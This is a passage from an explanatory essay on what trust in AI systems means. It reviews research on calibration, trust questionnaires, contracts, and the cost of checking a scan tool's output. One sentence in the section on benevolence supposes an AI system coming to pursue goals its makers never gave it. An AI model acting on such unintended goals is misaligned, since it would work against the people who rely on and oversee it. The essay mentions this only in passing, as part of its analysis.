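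Jieun Lee's replication has weaknesses too. She excluded three participants who let the vat run empty, which left nine, a very small sample for separating three closely correlated ratings. Some participants could not tell a control error from a display error. Participants also left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the late 1980s, but also notes that her participants may have lacked confidence in working the pump by hand.

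The wording of the ratings may explain more than any of this. To measure dependability, she asked participants how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", and to measure overall trust, how far they trusted the pump. These are almost the same question, so the agreement between the answers may show little more than that people who say they trust a pump also say they can count on it. To measure faith, she asked whether the pump would cope with other plant states in the future, which is harder to answer after one session.

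Barber's idea of fiduciary responsibility lost the most meaning when it was translated into questions about a pump. For one of these questions, participants rated how far the pump performs "the task it was designed to do in the system", which amounts to whether the pump works. In the replication, this rating explained 76% of the variation in trust, compared with 62% for competence, but the two ratings were strongly correlated. Nobody asked the participants whether the pump put their interests before its own, which would be hard to answer about a pump.

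### Whose benevolence?

Lee and See write that loyalty, benevolence and shared values are the most fundamental elements of trust between people, and that all of them depend on the trustee having intentions. Automation has no intentions, but they argue that because people design it for a purpose, it "embodies the intentionality of the designers". On this view, a doctor who trusts a scan tool to serve her patients trusts what its makers meant it to do, provided someone has told her what that was.

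The answer rightly keeps benevolence separate from competence, since a company can want to help patients and still build a poor tool. It also explains why people who learn something discreditable about a manufacturer start to doubt products that have never failed them. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens et al., 2025) describes a security robot that patrols a car park. Someone who feels that it invades her privacy may come to mistrust the robot, its developers and the people who deployed it because she objects to its purpose, even though it does its job well.

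Lee and See's definition of purpose doesn't match the idea of benevolence. It measures whether people use a machine as its designers intended, even if the designers meant them no good. A gambler who feeds coins into a slot machine uses it as intended, and its designers intended him to lose, yet the machine rates highly for purpose under this definition. Lee and See could answer that they also speak of a positive orientation towards the trustor, which the slot machine's makers lack. But that is a separate requirement, because people can use a tool as intended whether or not its makers wish them well.

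It is also unclear whose intentions count. Suppose the engineers who built the scan tool set it to flag as few healthy patients as they safely could. The company's sales department then changes the default so that more patients come back for follow-up scans, and the hospital's managers change it again to shorten the queue. The tool the doctor uses reflects all three aims, so "the designers' intent" would have to include the intentions of everyone who shaped its behavior, and those may be incompatible.

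Some of the tool's behaviour may reflect nobody's intention. No engineer decided that it should treat portable scans as suspect; it learned to do so from the images the company used to train it. The designers' motives still matter, since well-meaning designers would presumably look for such patterns and correct them, but those motives don't explain this behaviour the way they would explain a setting someone chose. They would be an even poorer guide to the behaviour of an AI system that came to pursue goals its makers never gave it.

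The goodwill behind an AI tool may also not be directed at the person who trusts it. Kox and colleagues describe a benevolent partner as one with a genuine interest in the trustor's welfare, but the scan tool's makers have never met the doctor. At most they wish doctors and patients well in general, or they want repeat business and know that accurate tools bring it. Lee and See paraphrase benevolence as the trustee's motives being aligned with the trustor's. A purely commercial motive would be benevolent under that definition if the interests coincided. Such alignment may be all the doctor needs to decide whether to use the tool, but it falls well short of the goodwill that some philosophers count as the extra factor in trust.

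### A partner believed to be human

Lee and See also suggest that as machines take on human characteristics such as speech, people may ascribe motives to them whether or not they have any. If so, perceived benevolence could affect trust in a machine even if it were a mistake to attribute benevolence to it. One way to test this is to keep a partner's behaviour the same and change only what people believe the partner to be.

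In the pump experiments described earlier, reported in *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), trust affected the decision to hand over control whether participants believed their partner was a human or a machine, but the effect was weaker when they believed it was human. According to Lee and See, trust also developed similarly in both cases and dropped quickly when the partner's performance declined. People therefore seem to judge a machine's performance much as they judge a colleague's.

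The other difference is more fundamental. Participants' sense of how trustworthy they looked mattered only when they believed they were dealing with a human. Lee and See explain this by symmetry. Two people who work together each know that the other is forming an opinion of them, and each may behave well to earn a good one. An operator has no reason to think a pump is forming an opinion of her. The designers' intent wouldn't make the relationship mutual either, since they finished their work before she arrived and probably don't know she exists.

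Neither experiment measured benevolence directly. Kox and colleagues did, using a virtual partner that talked. They sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on two simulated military missions behind a guide that was supposed to detect explosives. The guide was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest, but an experimenter in the next room controlled both. On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the guide then explained what had happened. It attributed one explosion to an error, saying its sensor had been too weak, and the other to a choice, saying it had taken the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated its ability, benevolence and integrity on a five-point scale before the explosion, straight after it and again after the explanation.

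On the mission with the error, the robot's benevolence ratings fell from 3.7 to 3.2 after the explosion and recovered to 3.8 once it had explained itself. On the mission with the choice, they fell from 4.1 to 3.3 after the explosion, then to 2.7 after the explanation. Its ability ratings recovered only partly, to 2.9, after either explanation. So the students could regard the robot as well-meaning but not very capable, and they blamed it more for taking a deliberate risk than for having a weak sensor. A scale that measured only confidence in the robot's competence would have missed this difference.

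The human guide's ratings followed almost the same course, and Kox and colleagues found no significant difference between the two partners, though with 22 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Students also rated the soldier's human likeness at only 2.7 out of 5, against 2.2 for the robot, perhaps because both were computer game figures that gave instructions in audio messages the students couldn't answer. The symmetry that mattered in the pasteurisation plant was therefore largely absent, which may be why the two studies differ.

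Like Lee and See, Kox and colleagues hold that a robot's priorities come from its developers, and they do not conclude that robots have intentions. The ratings they collected fit that view but don't establish it, because a student who gave the robot a low mark for acting in her best interest may have been judging either the robot itself or whoever decided that it should put speed before her safety.

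## What people report when asked whether they trust an AI system

If trusting an AI system just means being confident that it works reliably, people who think a system is reliable should say they trust it, and their other opinions of it should make little difference. Researchers have plenty of data on this because they usually measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

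Whoever writes a questionnaire about trust has to decide beforehand what counts as trust. A researcher might ask a doctor whether a scan tool is accurate, dependable and consistent, and call the average of her answers her trust. That score can't show any trust that goes beyond reliability, because the questions cover nothing else.

### What the questionnaires count as trust

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote a questionnaire about trust in automation that is now the trust questionnaire AI researchers use most. They developed it from participants' answers rather than from a theory, asking people to describe trust, rate how closely various words were related to trust and distrust, and judge how similar pairs of words were. From the results they wrote 12 statements about "the system", seven favourable and five unfavourable. Because ratings of trust and distrust were strongly opposed, they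 concluded that the two were opposite ends of a single scale. Some later researchers therefore reverse the scoring of the unfavourable statements and combine all 12 into one score, while others score trust and distrust separately.

The statements "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" both count towards the same trust score. Suppose a doctor discovers that the maker of a scan tool passes images to an insurance company. On a scale from 1 to 7, she rates the tool 7 for reliability and 3 for integrity. A colleague who doesn't know this rates it 5 for each. Both average 5 on the two statements, although they disagree about the tool's reliability and its integrity.

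Malle and Ullman's 2021 questionnaire measures two kinds of trust separately. Eight of its 16 items measure *performance trust*, which covers reliability ("can count on") and capability ("skilled"). The other eight measure *moral trust*, which covers sincerity ("authentic") and ethicality ("has integrity"). In related research, Ullman asked people to sort 41 words and phrases connected with trust into as many groups as they liked. About three-quarters made four or more groups, and the names they gave the groups resembled the categories he had proposed. This suggests that people distinguish being skilled from being moral, though someone who distinguishes them may still consider only skill when deciding whether to trust a machine.

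In 2017, Chancey and colleagues adapted an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to measure Lee and See's three grounds of trust. They relabelled perceived reliability as performance, perceived understandability as process, and faith as purpose. But one of Madsen and Gregor's faith items is about believing the system's advice without being certain it is correct. A doctor could agree with that item without knowing why anyone built the system.

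Other questionnaires treat purpose and good intentions differently. The examples below come from *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026).

| Questionnaire | What participants rate | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and Gregor's, as relabelled by Chancey and colleagues | Whether they believe the system's advice without being certain of it | Purpose |
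| System trustworthiness scale | "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task" | Purpose |
| Trust in automation questionnaire | "The developers are trustworthy" | Intention of developers |
| Human–computer trust scale | Whether the system "will act in my best interest" | Benevolence |

A gambler could rate a slot machine highly on the second of these items and badly on the last, so two researchers who gave him different questionnaires from this table could reach opposite conclusions about how he regards the machine's purpose.

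Everett and colleagues list 12 questionnaires and judge that six contain items on both performance and morality. Some of the others come close to the narrow reliability definition. One has only three items, including "The AI assistant is reliable". Another, for AI features used at work, has an item on whether the feature will help the user do her job more efficiently and effectively, which is closer to the goal-attainment definition.

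The choice of questionnaire can change an experiment's result. Researchers used both Jian's questionnaire and Chancey's in four experiments with a total of 129 students at Old Dominion University. The students used a joystick for a tracking task in a simple flight simulator while an imperfect automated alarm helped them monitor the aircraft's systems. In one experiment, students with three tasks reported more trust in the alarm than students with two, but only on Jian's questionnaire. In another, a heavier workload affected reported trust only on Chancey's.

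The researchers then pooled the answers in a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether answers to statements meant to measure the same thing rise and fall together. Overall scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Answers to Jian's favourable statements predicted ratings of performance, process and purpose on Chancey's questionnaire, with small to medium effects, but answers to the unfavourable statements predicted none of them. The students all used the same kind of alarm in one laboratory's experiments, so the questionnaires might agree better for other systems. Still, an engineer who saw results from only one questionnaire could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how workload affects trust.

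Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's questionnaire on AI. Their 1,485 participants watched interactions with a chatbot or an automated vehicle in which the AI behaved in either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way. The assumption that all 12 statements measure one thing fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate. They argue that someone can have both at once. A doctor, for example, might trust a scan tool to find tumours but be wary of what its maker does with the images. However, the distrust statements are also the negatively worded ones, and people may answer negative wording differently whatever the topic, which could explain at least part of the result.

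### How far perceived reliability explains the answers

People's opinion of how well a system performs affects how much they say they trust it. According to Everett and colleagues, trust declines quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, which combined results from 65 articles. Performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it compared, but was relatively more important for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. Whether people thought a system followed rules benevolently also influenced their trust.

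The weaker result for chatbots and social robots might mean that people care more about the motives of a machine that talks to them, or that they find its performance harder to judge. A passenger notices when an automated car brakes late, but someone who asks a chatbot how to end a quarrel may never find out whether the advice was good. A meta-analysis also combines studies that used different questionnaires, so its measure of "trust" mixes several definitions.

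Claessens and Everett compared 20 AI systems in a 2026 preprint, which Everett and colleagues describe in their review. Higher ratings of performance and of morality both went with higher overall trust, but their relative importance varied. Performance was the stronger indicator for Google Maps, and morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it shares two authors with the review. However, the pattern agrees with separate research by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who found in 2022 that people strongly distrusted autonomous weapons and disapproved of their use in military strikes, largely because they saw them as less moral.

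On this evidence, the narrow reliability definition describes trust in a map application fairly well but trust in a killer drone badly. Few people would be reassured to learn that the drone hits its target 99 times in 100. The goal-attainment definition fits the drone better, because most people asked about it have no goal it would help them reach, and many will have goals it threatens, such as keeping civilians alive. Lee and See could therefore accept the finding and treat the moral ratings as a sign of whether people expect the system to work for or against their goals.

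A defender of the narrow definition could also question what the moral ratings mean, since people who like a product may rate it highly on everything. In a 2025 study of trust in a chatbot, Lalot and Bertram found that ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all reflected a single underlying factor. If all three ratings come from one general impression, ratings of morality could predict trust even when nobody has thought about the system's morals.

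However, one rating sometimes changes without the other. In the experiment with the robot guide, the robot's explanation for an explosion made a large difference to its benevolence ratings but none to its ability ratings. A general impression of the robot should have affected both.

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found similar differences for an AI assistant on a social media page. In July 2026 they showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion about updated COVID-19 vaccines alongside the assistant's panel. For some participants the panel only summarised the post, while for others it also included topic tags and a fact-check. About half of the panels had a short rationale headed "Why this analysis". The researchers had prepared the assistant's output in advance, so everyone in the same condition saw identical text.

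Participants then rated the assistant on a seven-point scale. It averaged 5.4 for ability (e.g. whether it had the expertise to analyse the post), 4.8 for integrity (e.g. whether it was honest) and 4.1 for benevolence (e.g. whether it had the participant's best interests in mind). A single average of about 4.8 would have hidden the gap between ability and benevolence. The benevolence score is hard to interpret because it is close to the middle of the scale. A participant might choose the middle because she thinks the assistant is moderately well disposed towards her, or because she thinks the question makes no sense for a panel on a web page.

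The three ratings also varied differently with how intelligent and how humanlike participants found the assistant. After adjusting for how humanlike it seemed, participants who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher rated its ability about 0.65 standard deviations higher, its integrity 0.49 higher and its benevolence 0.36 higher. Among participants who found it equally intelligent, those who rated it one standard deviation more humanlike rated its benevolence about 0.34 standard deviations higher, but did not give reliably higher ratings for ability or integrity.

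These connections are between answers to the same survey, so they do not establish causation. Mao and colleagues also varied the number of functions and the rationale at random. Participants who saw three functions were more likely to regard the assistant as having many, but neither the extra functions nor the rationale reliably changed any trust rating once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They analysed ability, integrity and benevolence as separate kinds of trust and did not ask which of these participants had in mind when they said they trusted the assistant. A user could rate the assistant 6 for ability and 2 for benevolence and still say she trusted its summary.

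*Understanding affective trust in AI* distinguishes cognitive trust, which is based on evidence of a system's capacities, from affective trust, which is based on feelings towards it. In 21 of 24 tests, people who saw an AI application as more benevolent reported more affective trust, even after allowing for their cognitive trust and their familiarity with the application. An experiment in the same paper tested whether changing the description would change perceived benevolence. Some participants read about "augmented intelligence" that "collaborates with" people, while others read about the same applications under the name "artificial intelligence". The wording made no significant difference to perceived benevolence or affective trust, so the experiment did not show that one produces the other.

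Some differences in reported trust have more to do with the person than with the system. In English data cited by Everett and colleagues, people's general tendency to trust others correlated at about 0.45 with their tendency to trust automated technology, so one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlations were weaker in Germany and Singapore. Two doctors could agree that the scan tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and still give different answers about whether they trust it, because one is less trusting in general.

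Answers also differ between countries. A systematic review of more than 500 studies from 62 countries found that average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. AI systems seem unlikely to be that much more reliable in Malaysia. The reviewers pointed to cultural values and people's experience with technology, and Everett and colleagues suggest that trust in governments to regulate AI may also play a part. They warn that such comparisons are difficult because people in different countries may use rating scales or understand the same statement differently.

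Groups can report similar levels of trust for different reasons. In an experiment with American and Indian participants, overall trust was similar in the two groups, but among the Americans, lower trust was associated with a worry that algorithms overlook what is distinctive about a person. A high average success rate does not resolve that worry. A patient with an unusual illness might accept that a scan-reading tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and still fear that hers will be one of the other five.

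Together, these findings count against the view that reported trust is only perceived reliability. The evidence that moral judgements cause people to trust a system is weaker than the number of correlations suggests, because most of the studies asked people for all their opinions at once.

### When people's answers and actions disagree

Lee and See separated trust from reliance, and later research on AI has found disagreements between the two in both directions.

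Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. According to Everett and colleagues, this may happen when they are anxious about new technology or think that using the system carries a high risk. A patient may say she trusts an AI system to diagnose skin conditions and still book an appointment with a dermatologist, because a mistake about a mole could kill her and the appointment takes only an afternoon. By "trust" she may mean that the system is usually right, which she can sincerely believe without being willing to risk her life on it.

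Other people act on advice from systems they say they don't trust. Claessens and colleagues studied moral advice across several cultures in another 2026 preprint. Participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but they changed their moral judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. This may be because people are reluctant to admit how much they trust a machine, or because the advice contained a good argument. A mathematician who has checked every line of a stranger's proof can accept it without trusting the stranger. Everett and colleagues note that researchers often call this kind of change persuasion rather than trust, so the same behaviour may count as evidence of trust in one study and not in another.

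In an October 2022 survey of 1,008 Americans, people supported the use of AI technologies that they distrusted, which the researchers called a "trust paradox". PsyPost's *The trust paradox of AI* reports that the survey covered police surveillance, armed drones, self-driving cars, general surgery and social media moderation. The paradox was strongest for police surveillance and weakest for social media moderation. But supporting a technology is different from relying on it. Someone who distrusts police surveillance may support it because he expects the police to point the cameras at other people, in which case he is not the one vulnerable to its mistakes.

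Researchers have also tried to observe trust with the *trust game*, in which one player sends some money to another, who decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the sender's trust. Some experimenters have put an AI system in the second player's place. Everett and colleagues object that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A human partner who returns money gives up something she could have kept, and trusting her partly means expecting her to do so. If an AI system has no use for money, a participant who sends it a large sum may only be guessing how somebody programmed the system.

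Trust ratings can still help predict behaviour. When Chancey and colleagues varied the errors of an alarm system, the ratings helped to explain why false alarms affected people's responses to the alarm, but not whether people refrained from acting while it was silent. A rating may therefore predict one way of depending on a system and not another, even for the same person and the same alarm.

### How people use the word, and whether they are right

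In another 2026 preprint, Landes, Claessens and Everett studied whether talk of trusting AI makes sense to ordinary speakers. They report that participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural thing to say, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. The preprint also suggests that people think of AI as the kind of thing that can have good intentions.

The contrast with the moon and the number five proves little on its own, because nobody gives either of them a job. Everyday tools are a harder comparison, because people sometimes say "I trust my car" or "I trust this brand", as the philosopher Deroy points out. A driver who says this about her car probably means that it will start in the morning, not that it has good intentions toward her. If "I trust the AI" sounds natural for the same reason, it fits the narrow reliability definition. The finding about good intentions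 matters more, because it suggests that at least some people mean something other than reliability.

Surveys can show how many people have each of these meanings in mind, and for which systems. They can also refute the claim that ordinary speakers never talk of trusting machines, or that they always mean reliability when they do. But many philosophers who call trust in AI a conceptual error argue that trust requires motives or commitments that AI systems lack, and a survey of users cannot show whether trust requires them or whether the systems have them. Everett and colleagues accept this distinction between what people say and what trust requires. They write that people may treat AI systems as social agents even if such systems cannot take part in a genuine relationship of trust.

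Usage still has some weight because "trust" is an ordinary word, and its speakers largely determine what it means. If most of them apply it to AI systems, a philosopher who restricts it to people should explain why. The restricted meaning could mark a difference that matters, such as the difference between being betrayed and being unlucky, or speakers could be mistaken about the facts. Someone who says she trusts a chatbot because it cares about her is using the word in a familiar way, but if the chatbot cares about nobody, her trust rests on a false belief. Another user who says he trusts it because it has given him the right train times all year may not be mistaken.

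## Calibrated trust and the decision to stop checking

A user who trusts a chatbot because it has given him the right train times all year can compare his confidence with its record. If he expects 99 right answers in 100 and gets 90, he is overconfident by nine percentage points. He can also work out how much harm the error does him and when he would do better to stop checking the answers. Being able to measure misplaced trust in this way is the best argument for the narrow reliability definition, which treats trust in a system as confidence that it will perform its function dependably, since nobody can keep a similar count of how well disposed a system is towards its user.

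### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as the trustor's belief about the trustee's trustworthiness, and calls it appropriate when that belief matches the trustee's actual trustworthiness. In the paper, trustworthiness can include benevolence and integrity, whereas the narrow definition counts only dependable performance. Under the narrow definition, a doctor's trust in a scan tool is appropriate when the tool is right as often as the doctor thinks it is.

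Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*. The scan tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, so a doctor who puts the figure at 95 is calibrated. One who puts it at 99.5 overtrusts the tool, and one who puts it at 80 shows what Lee and See call distrust, though she may think the tool is fairly good. Their own comparison is looser, because they think trust involves feeling and their diagram gives no units. It is hard to say whether a trust rating of 6 out of 7 is too high for a tool that is right 95% of the time. Treating trust as an estimated probability removes that difficulty.

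Someone can be calibrated on average and still fail to notice differences in reliability. Suppose the maker releases three versions of the tool in a year, which are right in 75, 85 and 95 of 100 cases, and the doctor estimates 84, 85 and 86. Her average is right, but she overestimates the worst version by nine points and underestimates the best by nine. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor *resolution*, because large changes in capability produce small changes in trust.

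*Specificity* is the degree to which trust reflects a particular part of a system or a particular moment. Suppose the maker adds a feature that measures growths, and it measures them badly. A doctor with high functional specificity goes on using the tool to sort scans but measures the growths herself. A colleague with a single opinion of the whole tool may accept the bad measurements or stop using the tool to sort scans. Trust with high temporal specificity changes when conditions change. If the scanner breaks down and the hospital uses an old one for a week, a doctor with this kind of trust becomes more cautious for that week only. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had low temporal specificity because they trusted their GPS as much after its antenna cable came loose as before.

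Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially as automation became better or worse, while other people's trust changed little. They also report that people with a strong general tendency to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than people with a weak one. Trusting people may therefore also be better at adjusting their trust in machines, a possibility Lee and See consider worth investigating.

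A more accurate belief does not always change what people do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A 2008 study of a combat identification aid found a closer connection between belief and behavior. Participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it more and relied on it more than those who did not.

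### Trust in a particular contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep a particular *contract*, meaning any behaviour, agreed or merely assumed, that the user counts on. A scan tool's contracts might be to sort scans correctly, keep the images private, and work equally well for men and women. A doctor may trust the tool to sort scans correctly but not to keep the images private, so saying only that she trusts it leaves unclear what she trusts it to do.

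A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Jacovi and colleagues add that she must see some risk, so a user who thinks nothing can go wrong does not trust the system in their sense. Distrust requires believing that the system cannot keep the contract and refusing to be vulnerable for that reason, so a person can lack trust in a system without distrusting it.

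Contracts also explain how a user can reasonably come to trust a poor system. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a system answers yes-or-no questions no more accurately than a coin toss. The user then learns from an explanation of how it works that it does much better on some kinds of case than on others. Its accuracy has not changed, but the user can now tell when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a system to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An overall reliability figure, such as the scan tool's 95%, does not supply those patterns.

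Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate scan tool with an attractive display. A doctor who trusts the tool because of the display may have the right degree of confidence in it. But her trust is unwarranted, even if the tool never fails, because she would be just as confident if the tool were inaccurate but had the same display. They cite a 2018 study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving the doctors' accuracy. In another study they cite, even data scientists with some understanding of the mathematics developed unwarranted trust.

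Warranted trust is *intrinsic* if the user understands how the system reaches its results and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning. It is *extrinsic* if it comes from the system's behaviour, for example in tests. Patients likewise trust one doctor because she can cite respected studies for her advice, and another because he has a long history of correct diagnoses.

Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to find out whether trust is warranted. A researcher measures users' trust in a system, makes the system better or worse, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

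The experiment is useful, but it shows that warranted trust and calibrated trust are different, although Jacovi and colleagues treat them as the same thing. Suppose a fault cuts the scan tool's accuracy from 95% to 70%, and a doctor lowers her estimate from 99.5% to 98%. Her trust has responded to the tool's trustworthiness, so it is at least partly warranted, but it is badly calibrated before and after the fault. The time between measurements matters too. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* presumably trusted their GPS because it had worked, which is a good reason. A researcher who disconnected the antenna and measured their trust a day later would have found no change and might have concluded that their trust had never been warranted.

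Jacovi and colleagues restrict their account of trust to automation that its user regards as having intentions. Otherwise, they say, the user only relies on it. Two doctors could then hold the same well-founded belief about the scan tool's accuracy and accept the same risk, but only the one who attributes intentions to the tool would trust it. Their test for warrant doesn't seem to require this restriction.

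### Trust as reliance without monitoring

A doctor who knows how often the tool is right must still decide whether to look at the next scan herself. Some philosophers define trust by that decision, as relying on something without monitoring it, or with less monitoring than one would otherwise do. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 2013 that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Lee and See make the related point that trust replaces supervision where direct observation has become impractical.

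The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo developed this idea in *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) for computer programs that deal with one another. In one of her examples, some programs buy goods in a market and others sell them. A buyer calculates the proportion of a seller's past actions that succeeded and compares it with a threshold. The threshold must exceed a minimum that depends on the risk and advantage the buyer could expect from doing the job itself, because otherwise the buyer would gain nothing by depending on another program. A seller above the threshold counts as trustworthy, and the buyer can leave it to act without supervision.

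Taddeo concludes that trust is a property that a purchase may have or lack, rather than a relation between buyer and seller like purchasing itself. A buyer who chooses a seller for its trustworthiness puts less effort and commitment into the purchase, and Taddeo calls this property of minimising effort "e-trust". Two programs can also do business without it. If the seller has no record, they begin like Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who dealt with each other before either had reason to trust. The record is specific to a task, so a program that is trustworthy at collecting data about someone's purchases may be untrustworthy at keeping that data private.

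These programs have no feelings and follow known rules, which makes the model clear but limits how much we can learn from it about doctors. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) applies the idea of reliance without monitoring to people's dealings with AI, using a model with several layers. The authors' institute at the University of Zurich, in a summary with the same title, explains that this model also applies to trust between people and covers both epistemic and pragmatic reasons to trust. For the scan tool, an epistemic reason might be evidence of its accuracy, and a pragmatic reason might be the hour a doctor saves by not opening every image.

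Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, went further and made trust a measure of reliance. He starts from what people expect when they rely on an AI system:

- Their reliance should be *appropriate*, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong.
- It should be *efficient*, without wasted time or effort.
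- It should be *calibrated*, in the sense that the system's real capabilities are what cause it.

Trust is the efficiency of appropriate reliance. Anyone who relies on a system therefore trusts it to some degree.

Ferrario illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but Bob spends far more effort doing so. He reads the system's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has asked an engineer to build him an interface to its technical details. He explains that "you can never be too sure". His reliance is as appropriate as his colleagues' but less efficient, so he trusts the system less than they do.

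Ferrario's account follows a mathematical model that he, Loi and Viganò published in 2023, in which trust falls as monitoring rises and grows with what they call the *stakes*. The stakes are the net gain someone expects from relying on the system, and they rise with that person's confidence that it will succeed. Ferrario acknowledges that the account needs a better explanation of how people form this confidence, and that nobody has tested the model systematically.

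### What a check is worth

Both Taddeo's threshold and Ferrario's idea of efficiency depend on comparing what a check costs with what it saves. The following example does this with invented figures and comes from neither of them. It uses four quantities:

- *r* is the probability that the system is right in a given case.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *m* is the cost of a check.
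- *d* is the share of errors that a check catches.

If the doctor doesn't check, she loses *L* whenever the tool is wrong, so each case costs her (1 − *r*)*L* on average. If she checks, she pays *m* every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so each case costs *m* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The check therefore saves (1 − *r*)*dL* on average, at a price of *m*. Not checking is cheaper when the price exceeds the saving, which happens when

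*r* > 1 − *m*/(*dL*).

Suppose an uncaught error costs 1,000, a check costs 5, and a check catches 80% of errors. The threshold is then 1 − 5/800, or 99.375%.

| How often the tool is right | Cost per case without checking | Cost per case with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 15 |
| 99.375% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 6 |

The scan tool's 95% accuracy is well below the threshold, so the doctor should check. If she wrongly believes that it is right 99.5% of the time, she will expect to save 1 per case by not checking. In fact, her expected loss is 50 per case without checking and 15 with it, so she loses an extra 35 per case, or 10,500 over a queue of 300 scans.

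The opposite mistake, trusting the tool too little, does much less harm. If the tool is right 99.5% of the time and the doctor believes it is right only 95% of the time, her needless checks result in a net loss of 1 per case. This loss could never exceed the 5 she loses by making each check. A doctor who puts the 95% tool at 90%, or even at 99%, loses nothing by her mistake, because she will check every scan, just as she would if she knew the true figure. Miscalibration affects the result only if it puts her on the wrong side of the threshold.

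The formula treats all errors alike, but a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm, so the doctor should consider how reliable each kind of result is and how much an error of that kind costs. In the earlier example of a rare disease, only one of the 932 patients the tool clears is sick. Its clear results are right about 99.89% of the time, which is above the threshold, so she could check only the suspect ones. But if missing the disease costs 20,000, the threshold for clear results rises to about 99.97%, and she should check those too.

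If a careless check catches only one error in ten, the threshold falls to 95%, and a doctor who uses the scan tool gains nothing by checking. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used the GPS receiver's own coordinates, so the plots could not have caught its error. The calculation assumes that the doctor knows *r*, which can be hard to establish.

### Too busy to check, or careful enough to check

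The night-shift doctor thinks her scan tool is poor but lets it sort her queue because she has no time to do otherwise. If trust is simply reliance without monitoring, she trusts the tool as much as an enthusiast who also uses it unchecked.

Taddeo can avoid this conclusion because her definition requires the trustor to choose the trustee for its trustworthiness. This doctor saves the same effort as one who trusts the tool, but depends on it because of the queue.

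Ferrario does not discuss someone who is too busy to check a tool because her queue of work is too long. His account implies that she trusts the tool to some degree, because she relies on it. Her trust is higher because she doesn't monitor the tool and lower because she has little confidence in it. He could add that her reliance is not calibrated, because it results from the queue rather than the tool's capabilities. That would explain what is wrong with her situation, but her trust would still rise whenever the queue got longer, which seems a poor description of someone whose opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

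In a version of this calculation, a doctor correctly believes that her tool is right 95% of the time. By day a check has a cost of 5, and she checks every scan. At night each check delays another patient, which raises the cost to 50. The reliability above which checking is not worthwhile falls to 93.75%, so she stops. Defining trust as the absence of monitoring implies that she begins to trust the tool at night, although her confidence in its reliability is still 95%. Under the narrow definition, which equates trust with that confidence, her trust stays the same and only the cost of a check changes. This is the more natural description, whether or not trust involves more than confidence.

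People also leave a system's output unchecked because little depends on it. When the harm from an error would not justify the effort of a check, even one certain to catch it, not checking is the better choice by the formula, however bad the system is. The retired radiologist who tries the tool on his old quiz may accept all its answers without trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues would say that trust is not in question because he faces no risk. Ferrario's inclusion of stakes helps here, because by his measure someone who expects to gain almost nothing from a system has little trust in it, even if they never monitor it.

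A doctor can check a tool's output without distrusting the tool. By day the doctor in the example checks every scan, and her estimate of the tool's accuracy is exactly right. Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of the tool's capability, and hers doesn't. She also doesn't distrust the tool by Jacovi and colleagues' definition if the contract is to be right in 95 of 100 cases, because she believes the tool can meet it.

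Ferrario considers a similar case in which Bob's hospital requires him to run certain checks on the AI system and record the reasons for his decisions. Ferrario holds that Bob can still come to trust the system highly, because his confidence in it can grow while the checks stay the same. He adds that the time Bob spends on the special interface lowers his trust on that occasion, but what he learns may justify fewer checks later.

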